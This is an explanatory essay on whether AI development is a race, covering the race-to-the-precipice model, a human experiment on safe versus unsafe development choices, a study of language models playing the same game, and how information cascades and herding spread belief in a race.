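# Is there an AI race? The fear of being left behind in research, business and policy

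## What people mean by an AI race and by missing out

Politicians, executives and scientists often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race. Vladimir Putin declared in 2017 that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". Two years later that view was commonplace in the world's capitals, according to *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a similar claim by President Donald Trump, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Both presidents were talking about countries, but a manager can say the same about a competitor, and a doctoral student about a laboratory on another continent. The race narrative is the idea that AI development is a contest that someone will win and the others will lose.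 It usually comes with a fear of being left behind.

In the strongest versions, the prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. People disagree about when it will arrive. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts collectively estimated a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues cite this survey and add that many now expect AGI within a decade, while a few writers think it is already here. The main contenders are the frontier companies, the firms that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Besides talented people, they most need compute, the computing power used to train and run models, which in practice means specialised chips and the electricity to run them.

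The idea of a decisive strategic advantage helps to explain why anyone would spend so much to be first. It means a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals lastingly, and the phrase goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen relays the writer Dan Wang's account of how such a lead might come about. An AI system might become so good at cyberattacks that its owner could cripple an adversary's military command. Or it might improve itself, within weeks or even hours, until no other laboratory or state could catch up. Wang doubts that this would work, because Chinese models trail American ones, but not by years, and the United States could not keep the atomic bomb to itself either. If Wang is right, a lead in AI is still worth having but is unlikely to be decisive.

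### Races and plain competition

Two bakeries on the same street are usually in ordinary competition. The one with the better bread sells more, but both make a living and neither ever wins outright. If the railway then offers a single station kiosk to the first baker with a fitted-out stall, they are in a race in the strict sense, a contest in which rivals try to reach the same goal and arriving first brings a much larger reward than arriving later. If each baker keeps buying a bigger oven because the other did, until both have debts and the same customers as before, they are in something like an arms race.

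Competitive pressure is the real loss an actor would suffer to rivals by going slower, whatever the actor believes. A baker who stops opening on Sundays loses that day's customers to the shop across the road, even if she never finds out where they went. Fear of missing out is the expectation of losing by not joining what one thinks others are doing, whether or not the loss is real. A baker acts on this fear when she hears at a trade fair that everybody is ordering an automatic dough machine and orders one too, without asking whether it has made money for anyone. The machine may still turn out to be a good buy.

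Psychologists use "fear of missing out" more narrowly. *The Comparative Trap* (2026), a study of problematic chatbot use, follows them in defining it as anxiety that others are having worthwhile experiences in one's absence. Its AI form is the fear of being marginalised for failing to master the tools. The wider definition does not require anxiety, because a finance director can approve a purchase for fear of missing out without feeling anxious.

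*To regulate or not* (2019) gives a simple mathematical model of a race in the strict sense. Developers work through a series of steps. Whoever finishes a step fastest collects a benefit *b*, and whoever completes the last step first collects a much larger prize *B*. Reaching some speeds may require skipping safety procedures, at the risk of a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. The large gap between *B* and *b* is what makes this a race. If the gap were smaller, the contest would be closer to ordinary competition, in which slower developers earn somewhat less each round but can still survive.

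AI might not be a race with a definite endpoint, even if the rivalry is fierce. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) call the case for such an endpoint speculative. They describe an alternative, the perpetual race, in which companies keep competing to stay ahead of each other with no finish line. Verity Harding, who directs a Cambridge project on AI and geopolitics, denies that AI has any finish line (Computer Weekly, *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*). A perpetual race still rewards speed, as long as going first brings at least a moderate advantage and no leader is yet too far ahead to catch.

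"Arms race" also has a technical meaning, which is stricter than its use in headlines. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which two or more nations of roughly comparable strength raise their military spending at abnormal rates because of each other, not for domestic reasons. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation normal; in an arms race, it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 25. Military AI did not come close to meeting this definition. One estimate put American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget.

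Those figures are old. The Pentagon's requests for AI money, on a narrower count, rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That growth of about 31 percent a year is well above Wallace's threshold, but the threshold applies to a country's total military spending, and a small item can grow very fast without changing the total much.

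*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* describes military AI as a security dilemma rather than an arms race. In a security dilemma, one state's defensive steps look threatening to another and provoke a response. This can do harm even without a surge in spending. Germany adopted chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas, and both armies ended up with a weapon that increased soldiers' suffering and gave neither side much advantage.

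### Three questions that need different evidence

People who disagree about "the AI race" are often answering different questions:

- Are the rivals racing?
- Do people believe that they are?
- Would being slower cost what people fear?

To find out whether rivals are racing, one has to look at where they put their money, what they keep secret and what goal they are trying to reach. Rendall and colleagues examine the United States and China this way and find it "far from clear" that the two are already racing, partly because they do not see the secrecy and technology controls that went with the nuclear arms race.

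*Mainframes*, a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 for passages that presented AI as a contest, including talk of arms races, a new Cold War, a "Sputnik moment", regional supremacy and battles for talent. The number of such articles grew over the period, but their share of all articles on AI peaked in 2015. Most writers used the idea of a contest to explain events. The Americans who used it to urge a change of course came most often from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. The sample is narrow (Reuters, *Foreign Affairs* and the defence outlet *Defense One*) and stops three years before ChatGPT. The study also measures only how people talk about AI, which doesn't establish whether a race exists.

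Being slow can do enormous harm even when there is no race. Between 1830 and 1890 Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, more than doubled their output per head, while Russia's grew by 7 percent. China had about a third of the world's manufacturing in 1790 and 6 percent in 1900. There was no finish line to reach first, and the losses did not depend on what anyone in Russia or China thought about them. (These lags lasted several decades, so they are weak evidence of what a company loses by being six months late.) There can also be a race in which falling behind matters less. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear arsenals, but Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute piece, finds it unclear that coming second, third or fourth to the bomb mattered nearly as much in the Cold War as it would have in the Second World War.

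### Pressure and belief can come apart

Because competitive pressure does not depend on belief, the two can occur in any combination.

| | People believe they are in a race | People do not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **Competitive pressure present** | Britain and Germany before 1914, each building warships against the other | A country that grows complacent while others adopt a new technology |
| **Competitive pressure absent** | Customers of a sound bank who hear a false rumour that it is failing, before anyone has withdrawn money | A company that deliberately enters a market late and loses nothing by it |

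The position of the company in the bottom right corner can make sense, because entering late has advantages. Askell and colleagues note that a late entrant can use the front-runner's research, knows more about the market, and has a better idea of what regulators will allow. They cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of going first.

The bank is a classic example from the sociologist Robert Merton, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) applies it to expectations about AI. While everyone stays calm, a customer who waits loses nothing. Once enough people act on the rumour, the bank fails, and those who waited lose their savings. So a case can move from the bottom left corner to the top left solely because of how people act.

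Writers who dislike the race narrative give the least attention to the top right corner, where people miss a real race. They have good reason to worry about false alarms, because hurry is dangerous. Schedule pressure during the development of the American military's V-22 Osprey aircraft led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. But missing a real race is also an error, and the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) includes a warning about it, although the essay collection sets out to challenge the arms-race framing. In it, Kono Taro, a former Japanese foreign minister, draws on Japan's experience to warn that middle-sized powers lose influence when they become complacent about technological change. Harding, in the same collection, accepts that competition between nations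 over AI is inevitable.

### Four contests under one name

People use "the AI race" for at least four different contests. In one, governments compete for military and economic power, with the United States and China far ahead of the rest. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), written at the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, divides this contest in two. For the two leaders, AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post". Other states can get AI that is good enough for their purposes without building frontier models themselves, as long as freely available models keep catching up with the frontier within months. Späth argues that most governments are mistakenly preparing for the leaders' contest, which they cannot win.

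Frontier companies compete for customers, investors, compute and staff, and some of them compete to build AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, says the actual race to AGI is between companies, most of them American.

A firm that only buys AI, such as a bank or a hospital group, has to work out whether competitors using AI tools will serve people better or more cheaply than it can without them. It is not trying to reach AGI, and its suppliers will sell the same tools to its competitors. Researchers can also be in a priority race, a contest to publish the same finding first. This is closer to a race in the strict sense than most of what companies do, because most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first.

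A claim that is true of one of these contests may be false of another. For example, even an intense rivalry between the United States and China does not give an insurer in Ohio a reason to buy a chatbot.

### The debate from 2018 to 2026

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separated the dangers of race talk from those of an actual race when few others did. They worried that either could lead developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. They wrote that the talk also reflected real shifts in strategy, as companies competed for a small pool of talented researchers and states such as China announced that they meant to lead. Ó hÉigeartaigh now goes further, and attributes the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) almost entirely to people and organisations tied to the United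 States. Security specialists have been debating a slightly different question. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, considers whether the greater danger lies in the ambiguous years before AGI or in the rush to reach it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, June 2026), the historian Niall Ferguson takes it as given that there are "two barely controlled AI races". One is between the two superpowers and the other is between around five companies, though he allows that the number could be as low as two or as high as a dozen. He argues that neither race is regulated in any meaningful sense, so only money and physical limits such as chips and electricity limit the competitors. He compares the companies to mafia families fighting over a new market, and the superpowers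 to those of the years before the Cuban missile crisis. He wants a binding pact among the companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, and an arms control agreement between Washington and Beijing.

Much of Ferguson's evidence for the superpower race comes from the United States, including the Trump administration's stated aim of "global AI dominance" and Anthropic's call in May 2026 for the country to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Ferguson relies more on inference for China, reasoning that a country behind in advanced chips and frontier models has rational grounds to feel insecure. China's minister of state security has also written of the need to protect strategic assets. This suggests that China has something to fear from being slower, but it is weaker evidence that China is trying to reach AGI first.

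Six weeks later, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) flatly rejected Ferguson's remedy in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They start from the premise that AI can greatly amplify a state's power, which they say explains the soaring investment by the United States, China and others. The Cambridge essayists object instead to Ferguson's starting point. They worry less about whether the arms-race framing is accurate than about whether it could become self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October, share some of that worry. They do not think China is bent on racing to superintelligence yet, but they think it may feel compelled to start if the race narrative takes hold.

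## When being first pays, and what people do when they fall behind

Whether China, or anyone else, would be right to feel compelled to race depends on what arriving first would bring. Even a large prize justifies hurrying only if someone else wants it too and delay makes it harder to get. A drug company with no competitor, for example, can take an extra year over its trials.

Economists modelled such contests long before anyone applied the models to AI. In Glenn Loury's patent race (1979), several firms pay for research without knowing when it will succeed, and whoever succeeds first takes the whole reward. With more firms, the invention arrives earlier on average, but money is wasted because each firm ignores the losses its success would cause the others. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole (1985) looked at two firms deciding when to adopt a technology that gets cheaper every year. Both would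 like to wait for a lower price, but if adopting first brings a large enough advantage, each has a reason to move slightly before the other. The first adoption therefore happens earlier and earlier, until going first is worth no more than going second. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, start from both models but note that competition can also weaken the incentive to innovate.

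In these models, a firm that hurries risks only its money, but people worry that hurrying to build AI also makes it more dangerous, possibly for everybody.

### How a close rival lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that danger as a competition between several teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

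A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the best team leads the second by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower has two options:

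- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth 1 − *e* to the follower, so the follower expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can undercut. To make up for its weaker capability, it has to drop its own safety just below *s* − *D*. It then wins, and expects about *s* − *D*.

Undercutting brings no gain as long as *s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or *s* = 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this result. A lead of 0.2 gives the following results.

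| Enmity *e* | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

If the leader kept its safety at 0.5 after enmity rose to 0.8, the follower would expect a payoff of 0.1 from staying behind and 0.3 from undercutting, so it would undercut. The technology and the lead are the same in every row, so a story that only doubles people's dread of a rival's victory halves the leader's safety.

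The story's effect depends on which team believes it, though. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, *e*, but their derivation uses only the follower's. However hostile the leader is, each time the follower cuts its precautions, the leader can cut its own just enough to get back in front. The spiral stops when the follower decides that winning is no longer worth the risk. So a story that frightens only the leader changes nothing in the model, unless it also convinces the leader that the follower has become more hostile. In that case, a leader that has to fix its safety level in advance will lower it in response to enmity that may not exist.

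Surprisingly, knowledge also tends to make disaster more likely in the model. Take two teams whose capabilities are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. At full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if no team knows any capability, including its own. It rises to 67 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and is the same if everyone knows everything. At *e* = 0.5, the three figures are 0, 56 and 42 percent. Ignorance is safest in both cases, because a team that doesn't know it is narrowly behind can't choose a small cut in safety to close the gap. Publishing every team's progress could therefore make a race more dangerous, although secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need, according to the same paper.

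Adding competitors usually raises the chance of disaster too. With full enmity and no information, it is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. In every version of the model, the chance falls when skill matters more than risk-taking, because teams then gain less by skimping on safety.

Later work keeps many of these factors. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states and examines their enmity, their relative technical knowledge and how steeply safety trades off against performance. Stafford and Trager (2022) ask when two rivals can agree that the laggard will give up one kind of technology in return for the leader sharing other discoveries. If being first brings a large advantage, such a deal can prevent a race only when the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. A plausible reason is that a laggard close behind would rather keep competing,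 while one far behind poses too little threat for the leader to offer a deal. A big lead can therefore make a race harder to prevent, although in the 2013 model it always makes the leader safer.

### Does AI have a finish line?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be powerful enough to be worth all this. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that it won't be. Like Harding, the two law professors see no finish line. In military AI, rivals keep accumulating capabilities and copying each other's, whereas the space race had a finish line in the Moon landing. The only way to win permanently would be to use a temporary lead to conquer the other side, wreck its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. They think politicians who have this in mind should say so openly.

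Their second argument is that knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up may speed up its rivals too. Google published the design behind today's language models, the transformer, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about how it built o1, but rivals knew that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Followers can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another.

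Some leads last for decades, and Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. They explain that these leads rest on factories, enormous investment and unwritten know-how, while AI advances spread through papers, products and staff who change jobs. This distinction is fair for ideas but weaker for compute, which depends on those chips. A leader with ten times the compute can do more with an idea even after everyone has it. Arbel and Tokson partly accept this, since they think a sustainable lead could come from chips, data centres and electricity.

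Arbel and Tokson make a stronger case against lasting commercial dominance. A social network gets more useful as more people join, which makes it hard to leave. AI models have little of this effect, and customers often switch to whatever is cheaper or better. Leading companies swap places in the rankings from month to month. Arbel and Tokson still acknowledge good arguments on both sides, because a company may gain a lasting advantage through lower costs or models that work better unsupervised.

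The strongest argument that the race has a real finish line is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, which then does the same. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible in how much AI engineering now depends on AI coding agents. They cite an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century's worth of technological progress could plausibly fit into a decade. At that pace, a four-month delay would equal more than three years of progress at the old speed. DeepSeek's quick response to o1 is therefore reassuring only if progress does not speed up. It also depended on OpenAI releasing o1. A company that used its best system only for its own research would not reveal that a new method worked, and its rivals would have to find out through departing staff or espionage.

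Arbel and Tokson answer that self-improvement gives a durable lead only if its returns are exponential. If capability doubles every three months, a rival four months behind will always have about 40 percent of the leader's capability. But if capability rises by a fixed amount each month, the same rival's relative disadvantage shrinks towards zero. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, because these are normal in technology and because the supply of chips and electricity will eventually limit the pace. They may be right about the long run, but a leader who wants to use its advantage against a rival needs it to last only long enough to act.

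Some analysts worry that in that time a superintelligent system could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing gets through. Rendall and colleagues, by contrast, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence were behind them. Others think espionage would make any lead short-lived. Arbel and Tokson add that many Chinese nuclear systems aren't connected to networks, so they would be hard to reach with a cyberattack.

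A decisive strategic advantage would therefore need very fast progress, a method that stays secret, enough hardware to exploit it, and some way around nuclear weapons. Nobody has shown that all four would occur together. But even a small chance of permanent subordination could persuade a government to spend heavily, so the evidence that knowledge leaks weakens the case for racing without settling it.

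### Racing for something that is bad to win

A real finish line would not by itself make it wise to race. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interests. She imagines chess champions playing aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but the event isn't a chess tournament, and their strategy won't win them a prize. Similarly, the fact that many people are trying to build AI very fast doesn't show that going fast is good for them, even from a selfish point of view.

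Grace also imagines several cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that its enemies will get a horse in first. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. She asks whether seeing other cities do this is a good enough reason to pull the biggest horse into your own town square.

The obvious reply is that if the rival is going to build a dangerous AI anyway, holding back protects nobody. Some invented numbers in the terms of the 2013 model show when this reply works. Suppose that racing means building AI at a safety level of 0.2, that waiting would allow 0.8, and that enmity is 0.5. If both teams make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins. Each team's expected payoff is then:

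| | Rival races | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Team races** | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| **Team waits** | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Racing is slightly better than waiting if the rival races, but much worse if the rival waits, because it then turns a likely success into a likely disaster. So the reply works only if the rival really is committed to racing.

Grace argues that people too easily take this commitment for granted. They see that AI is a race, infer that rivals have every incentive to keep going, and give up on persuading them to stop, even though that incentive is what's in dispute. A rival with the payoffs in this table would also prefer to wait if it trusted the other team to wait too. If the treasure is near certain, or if waiting wouldn't make AI safer, the payoffs change and racing can make sense.

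### What people did in a race game

People in role-play exercises race quite readily. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which races broke out between companies, between companies with state backing, and directly between states. A race between two American technology firms could lead them to ignore or minimise safety work. Role-play helps show how a crisis might unfold, but so much happens at once that it is hard to tell what made the players hurry.

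Fernández Domingos and Han ran a controlled experiment instead. They recruited people online and matched them in pairs. Each person played a company in a "technological race" for "technological supremacy". (The instructions did not mention AI.) In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid better right away:

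| Choices in a round | This player earns | The opponent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 1 | 1 |
| This player Safe, opponent Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| This player Unsafe, opponent Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Both Unsafe | 2 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20 percent chance of being the last, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest then won 100 points, worth £2. Players who tied got 50 each.

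At the end of the game, only winners, including those who tied, could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. The chance of this was the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine faced a 40 percent chance of losing everything.

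Using the researchers' payoff formulas, one can work out what a player would expect from always playing Safe or always playing Unsafe.

| Strategy against strategy | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

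At a maximum risk of 10 percent, a player has every reason to hurry. At 60 percent, the game has the same structure as Grace's problem, and a player does better by matching the other's choice of Safe or Unsafe. Real players could also switch between the two. For instance, a player who chose Unsafe once and Safe from then on could beat someone who always played Safe by half a step, with very little risk. At 90 percent, however, winning by always playing Unsafe is worth almost nothing, and the researchers calculate that deliberately staying half a step behind can be better.

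Most people didn't adjust that much. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onwards. They chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Participants chose Unsafe more than half the time even in the group where mutual Unsafe choices were ruinous.

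Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six coin-flip gambles, to predict how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the early behaviour. That group played Unsafe more often than the other two, but the comparison was not part of the original plan.

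Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns in how the games unfolded. The most reliable predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. In their two full statistical models, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high after an opponent's Unsafe move, for a player who had just played Safe and was in a typical race position (*p* = 0.001 and 0.002). In the type of analysis they had registered in advance, the association fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.057). Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, analysed the same human data with a different method and also found that the opponent's last move mattered most. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that each round's choice depends on everything that came before, so these associations don't prove that one player's move caused the other's.

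The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is much weaker. In the two full models, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. This effect was significant in the model that accounts for the player's choice in round one (*p* = 0.048) but not in the other, which is otherwise identical (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those further ahead *more* likely to choose it again. In the simpler models, which average over these situations, being ahead also goes with slightly more Unsafe play, though not significantly. "Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development" therefore overstates the evidence. The data better support the claim that people tend to match an opponent who takes risks.

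Pham and colleagues also calculate that human winners played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Since Unsafe moves put players in front, this difference doesn't mean that being in front makes people reckless.

Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which players gradually copy more successful strategies. Pham and colleagues report that, at its standard settings, the model predicts Unsafe play rates of 99.2, 98.0 and 1.9 percent for the three risk levels, which are very different from how people played. To get close to the human results, Fernández Domingos and Han had to give success very little weight and random variation much more. So the model can reproduce the broad pattern, but it explains little about why people behaved as they did.

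The stakes were a few pounds and the players weren't AI developers, so the percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts. A more basic limitation is that every participant had a rival to beat, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition and how much from the higher pay in each round.

### When only the story changes

To isolate the effect of the race narrative, an experiment would have to keep the payoffs fixed and change only whether people hear that they are in a race. No published experiment appears to do this with human players in an AI race game. Fernández Domingos and Han used the same race story for everyone and varied the danger.

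Pham and colleagues did vary the story, but with AI models as players. They kept the rules of the game fixed and gave a small Qwen language model eight different stories. It played Unsafe 0 percent of the time in some stories, including the one about technology, and up to about 33 percent of the time in others. But the model understood the game poorly. On the comprehension test for this part of the study, it updated the state of the race correctly only 12.5 percent of the time and worked out the final score correctly 17.2 percent of the time. The result shows that wording can change a confused model's output, but it is little evidence of how a race story affects a company's board.

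In another part of the study, the researchers changed how they described the company's executive. With no description, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played Unsafe more often when it was last (33 percent) than when it was leading (20 percent). When they described the executive as very willing to take risks, it played Unsafe more often when it was leading (63 percent) than when it was last (50 percent). This was a small exploratory test, but it is another reason not to assume that whoever is behind always takes more risks.

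The closest experiments with people concern opinions about policy. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a survey from the AI governance research centre GovAI, gave Americans different arguments about an arms race with China. An argument for staying ahead of China barely changed opinion. A warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war lowered agreement with more investment in military AI by 27 percent. But the researchers had first told every group, including the one that read no argument, that "leading analysts" believed an arms race was beginning. The survey therefore shows only the effect of adding further arguments to that claim, not the effect of the claim itself. The respondents may also have heard about staying ahead so often that one more short article made little difference.

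In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy in a preregistered field experiment. Emails containing a story got 34 percent more engagement than a control email with background on the organisation, and emails containing expert information got 28 percent more. Economic arguments did no better than ethical ones. The researchers add in LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) that this held regardless of political party. Engaging with an email is very different from voting for a law, but the result is evidence against the idea that politicians are especially responsive to talk of competition.

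The best evidence that other people's choices can change what someone does with AI comes from a study of parents. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child, worth $60. Parents named a price for each of four situations, in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of other teenagers in their state used AI. Their answer for the situation closest to reality determined whether they received the subscription or a sum of money instead. The average price was more than 60 percent higher when 80 percent of other teenagers used AI than when 20 percent did.

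Some of the parents also read that students who had studied with unrestricted AI did nearly 20 percent worse on a later test of quantitative reasoning taken without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about what AI does to children's skills, but they were willing to pay just as much. They were also more likely to prefer a world in which no students used AI (57 percent, compared with 44 percent of the other parents).

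Bursztyn and colleagues checked whether parents were treating popularity as a sign of quality, and found little evidence of it. They conclude that the parents were responding to social pressure, mainly the fear that their child would fall behind. Their experiment didn't measure whether children without the subscription actually fall behind. If schools grade children against each other, the parents may have been responding to a real disadvantage, which grows as more families subscribe.

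## How belief in a race spreads without new evidence

The parents in that experiment don't seem to have taken AI's popularity as proof of quality, but people in other settings do. A manager who sees competitors buying AI may reasonably suspect that they know something she doesn't. But if they bought it because they saw others buying it, a whole industry can become convinced without anyone learning anything new. Social scientists have described several ways this can happen. Because everyone ends up doing the same thing in each case, it takes more specific observations to tell them apart from each other and from a justified belief.

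### Information cascades

An information cascade happens when people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even if everyone is perfectly rational. The model can be applied to bakers who decide, one after another, whether to buy an automatic dough machine. The machine is equally likely to be worth buying or not. Each baker tries it privately, and the trial gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. Each also sees what earlier bakers chose, but not how their trials went.

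Anna goes first and follows her trial. Suppose it goes well and she buys. If Ben's trial also goes well, he buys too. If it goes badly, it exactly cancels what he infers from Anna's purchase, so he tosses a coin. Clara then sees two purchases. She knows that Anna's trial went well and that Ben's probably did, so she should buy even if her own trial goes badly. Others therefore can't infer the result of her trial from her purchase, so everyone after her is in the same position and buys too. Two refusals start a cascade of refusals in the same way. If Anna and Ben choose differently, Clara follows her own trial, as Anna did.

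If the machine really is worth buying, the first two bakers' choices have these probabilities:

| Anna and Ben | How it happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both buy | Both trials go well (0.7 × 0.7), or only Anna's does and Ben's coin favours buying (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5) | 59.5% |
| Both refuse | Both trials go badly (0.3 × 0.3), or only Anna's does and Ben's coin favours refusing (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5) | 19.5% |
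| They differ | The trials conflict and Ben's coin favours his own trial | 21% |

Since the process starts again whenever the two differ, the chance of ending in the wrong cascade is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or 24.7 percent, about one in four. If each trial has accuracy *p*, the chance of a correct cascade is *p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)], which gives 75.3 percent for *p* = 0.7. After ten bakers, the chance that no cascade has begun is 0.04 percent.

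A thousand bakers who pooled their trial results would almost certainly get the right answer. Even three who compared results and went with the majority would be right 78.4 percent of the time, more often than the thousandth baker in the queue.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains how a respected leader can make things worse. If Anna's trial were 71 percent accurate and everyone knew it, Ben and everyone after him would always follow her, and the whole queue would be right only 71 percent of the time. According to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted from most junior to most senior, which prevents this problem. Companies follow the opposite order when they wait to see what a few famous technology firms do.

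Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, a single public test result can break it, even one no more reliable than one baker's trial, whereas a belief based on a thousand pooled trials would barely change. A sudden change of mind after modest news therefore suggests a cascade. Comparing groups that can't see each other also helps, since good evidence should lead them to similar conclusions. The 2021 review describes an experiment with several separate online music markets, where people could see what others in their own market had downloaded. The popularity rankings in these markets had little in common.

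Cascades are less likely when people can choose how much to spend. If Ben could buy a smaller machine, later bakers could infer his doubts from his order. AI budgets vary in size, so this is a serious limitation of the cascade explanation, although outsiders often see only the announcement of an AI project and not its cost. Economists have also objected that market prices reveal what investors know. *On the Robustness of Herds* (Chari and Kehoe, 2002) argues that herds can still form despite both objections if investors can choose when to invest.

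*Herding Through Booms and Busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) builds this kind of learning into a model of the whole economy. A new technology arrives, and nobody knows how productive it is. If it is unproductive but early information happens to be too optimistic, investors spend heavily. Others take the spending as a sign that the technology is good and invest too, until disappointing results end the boom. The model shows that rational investors could produce such a cycle, but not that any particular boom happened this way.

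### Following the crowd to protect a reputation

Managers may also follow others to protect their careers. Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) models managers who ignore substantial private information and copy each other's investments because they worry about how the job market will judge them. Some of these managers have good judgement and others are only guessing. Employers try to tell them apart by what each manager chose and how the investment turned out.

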